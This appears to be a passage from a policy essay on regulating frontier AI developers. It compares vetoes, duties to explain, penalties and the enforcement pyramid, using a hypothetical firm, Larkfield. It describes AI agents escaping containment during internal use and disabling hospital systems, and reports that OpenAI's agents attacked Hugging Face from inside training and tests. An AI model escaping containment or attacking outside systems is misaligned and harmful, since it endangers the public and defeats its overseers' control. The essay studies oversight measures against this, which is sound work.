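Larkfield trains another model in January and plans to release it in June. In March, while staff are using it for internal research, its agents escape and disable hospital systems in several countries. The official can veto releases, but Larkfield has not asked to release anything. OpenAI's agents likewise attacked Hugging Face from inside the company's own training and tests, though they did far less damage.

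To prevent this, a veto has to cover large training runs and internal use. The official might approve the work in stages, reviewing Larkfield's security before training starts, then having someone test the model before staff give it access to other systems.

Even then, agents may act faster than the official can. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices pass a preset level. She could require a similar automatic cut-off that ends a run as soon as an agent reaches an outside network. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had no such cut-off during the escape of 20 September.

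Explanations have to arrive while the work is going on. A quarterly summary might not describe the March escape until April, so the official needs immediate reports or an evaluator inside the company. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a two-layer system for risks that build up inside developers, which it describes as a gap in current governance. One layer would pass reports from whoever finds a problem, through a coordinator, to the people who can defend against it. The other would set buffers, an idea borrowed from bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. The paper proposes that governments and laboratories pilot this design, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

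Penalties are most useful for faults an inspector can see before an accident, such as a badly sealed test environment, because a fine imposed after hospitals have failed can only deter the next company.

### Published weights

Finally, suppose Larkfield posts a model's weights online on Monday, and by Friday thousands of people have copies. On Saturday the official learns that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. She can fine Larkfield, but neither of them can get the copies back. Someone might misuse a copy five years later, when Larkfield no longer exists.

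A veto is most valuable here, but the official can use it only once. She should test the model without its filters, since users can remove them, and consider what people might do with it as other tools improve. If she is unsure, she could first require Larkfield to offer the model through its own servers for six months, during which the company can still withdraw it.

An explanation has to come before publication to affect her decision. Afterwards, an honest account of the model's abilities could still help doctors and security teams prepare.

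A veto won't stop a thief from stealing the weights, so the official also needs to inspect Larkfield's security and penalize weaknesses. A veto also doesn't bind a foreign developer. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment. The share was also below 30% on an indicator that includes open-source models.

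### The five routes compared

The table shows when each power can act and what it needs.

| Route | Duty to explain | Later penalty | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Helps before release if an expert can read the test method in time | Has little effect on people who see no breach, unless the law specifies the test | Helps before release if the official has better evidence than the developer |
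| Hidden test result | Turns silence into a lie that someone may be able to prove | Deters executives when they decide what to hide, if exposure is likely and costly | Fails if the official relies on a false file, and gives the developer more reason to lie |
| Race between developers | Changes little among companies that already agree, but may persuade legislators | Works before they go ahead if it binds every company and outweighs the gain | Stops domestic developers together, but needs foreign governments to stop the rest |
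| Harm in training or internal use | Has to arrive during the work, from someone with inside access | Can punish weak containment before an accident, but comes too late after a catastrophe | Misses the harm if it covers only releases, so it has to cover earlier steps |
| Published weights | Has to come before publication to affect the decision | Can't recall copies, and the developer may be gone when someone misuses one | Works only before publication, and doesn't stop theft |

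### Why each power needs the others

The official can't use her veto well without explanations from Larkfield, which holds most of the information she needs. But Larkfield has little reason to explain itself carefully if a poor answer has no consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues make this point about their own proposal to record who made each decision, saying that the name serves no purpose if the record can't change anything.

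After a near meltdown at one plant, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety at all of them. *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017) calls it one of the most effective self-regulatory schemes in the world, but some plants ignored its advice, its warnings and pressure from their peers. After five years of frustration, the institute turned to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. The two bodies worked together, with the institute handling the milder measures and the commission supplying the threat of closure.

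The White House accord on AI gives auditors no comparable threat to fall back on when a company ignores them.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's powers in an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, she sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the top, she suspends the company's license and finally revokes it. When the company starts to cooperate, she becomes lenient again.

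Ayres and Braithwaite recommend starting gently because companies have mixed motives. Braithwaite saw nursing home managers make expensive improvements simply because the law required them, even though they faced almost no risk of punishment. Treating such people as crooks makes them resentful and less willing to regulate themselves. They also cite an estimate from wartime price control in the United States: 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably obey if the threat to punish the 5% was credible.

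The middle steps make the threat credible, because a regulator whose only serious power is to close a company will seldom dare to use it. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of taking a television station off the air, which is politically impossible for all but the most extraordinary offences. A regulator with several steps available can answer each refusal with a slightly harsher penalty, so the company gains nothing by stalling.

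The theory also predicts that a regulator with severe powers in reserve can do more of its work by persuasion. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, including drug regulators that could keep a product off the market. But the study couldn't measure whether those agencies achieved more than others. Severe powers also cost money, and *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) accepts that they make heavy demands on the state.

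This approach is weak against catastrophic risk because escalation takes time and assumes that the regulator and the company will meet again. If the official allowed Larkfield 30 days at each of the first four steps, she would need 120 days to reach a suspension, and Larkfield could publish its weights on the first day. Gunningham and Sinclair advise against gradual escalation where there is a serious risk of imminent catastrophic or irreversible damage, or where the regulator has only one chance to influence the company. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves accept that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking company in a one-off encounter.

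One-off encounters are a less serious problem for most frontier AI work, because the same few developers release new models every few months and will need the official's goodwill again. They are a serious problem when a company publishes weights, or is close to bankruptcy and has little future to protect. Lack of time is a problem whenever the damage is irreversible.

The official could therefore use the pyramid for late reports, vague answers and minor security faults, but require Larkfield to get her approval before any step that could cause irreversible harm. While Larkfield waits, she can still be courteous and explain what concerns her and which test would resolve it.

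Baldwin and Black, citing the legal scholar Karen Yeung, point out another flaw in the pyramid. A regulator who responds to how cooperative a company is may be lenient with a helpful company that has done great harm and harsh with an uncooperative one that has done little. This matters in the case of Larkfield's honest mistake, because its staff would have cooperated fully while releasing a very dangerous model.

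The official can avoid this by basing her veto on the danger and her penalties on the company's conduct. She would block the model whose danger the company had honestly misjudged, without fining anyone. She would fine the executives who hid a test result, even if their model later proved harmless. Larkfield would then risk losing much more by hiding a bad result than the launch it would lose by reporting it.
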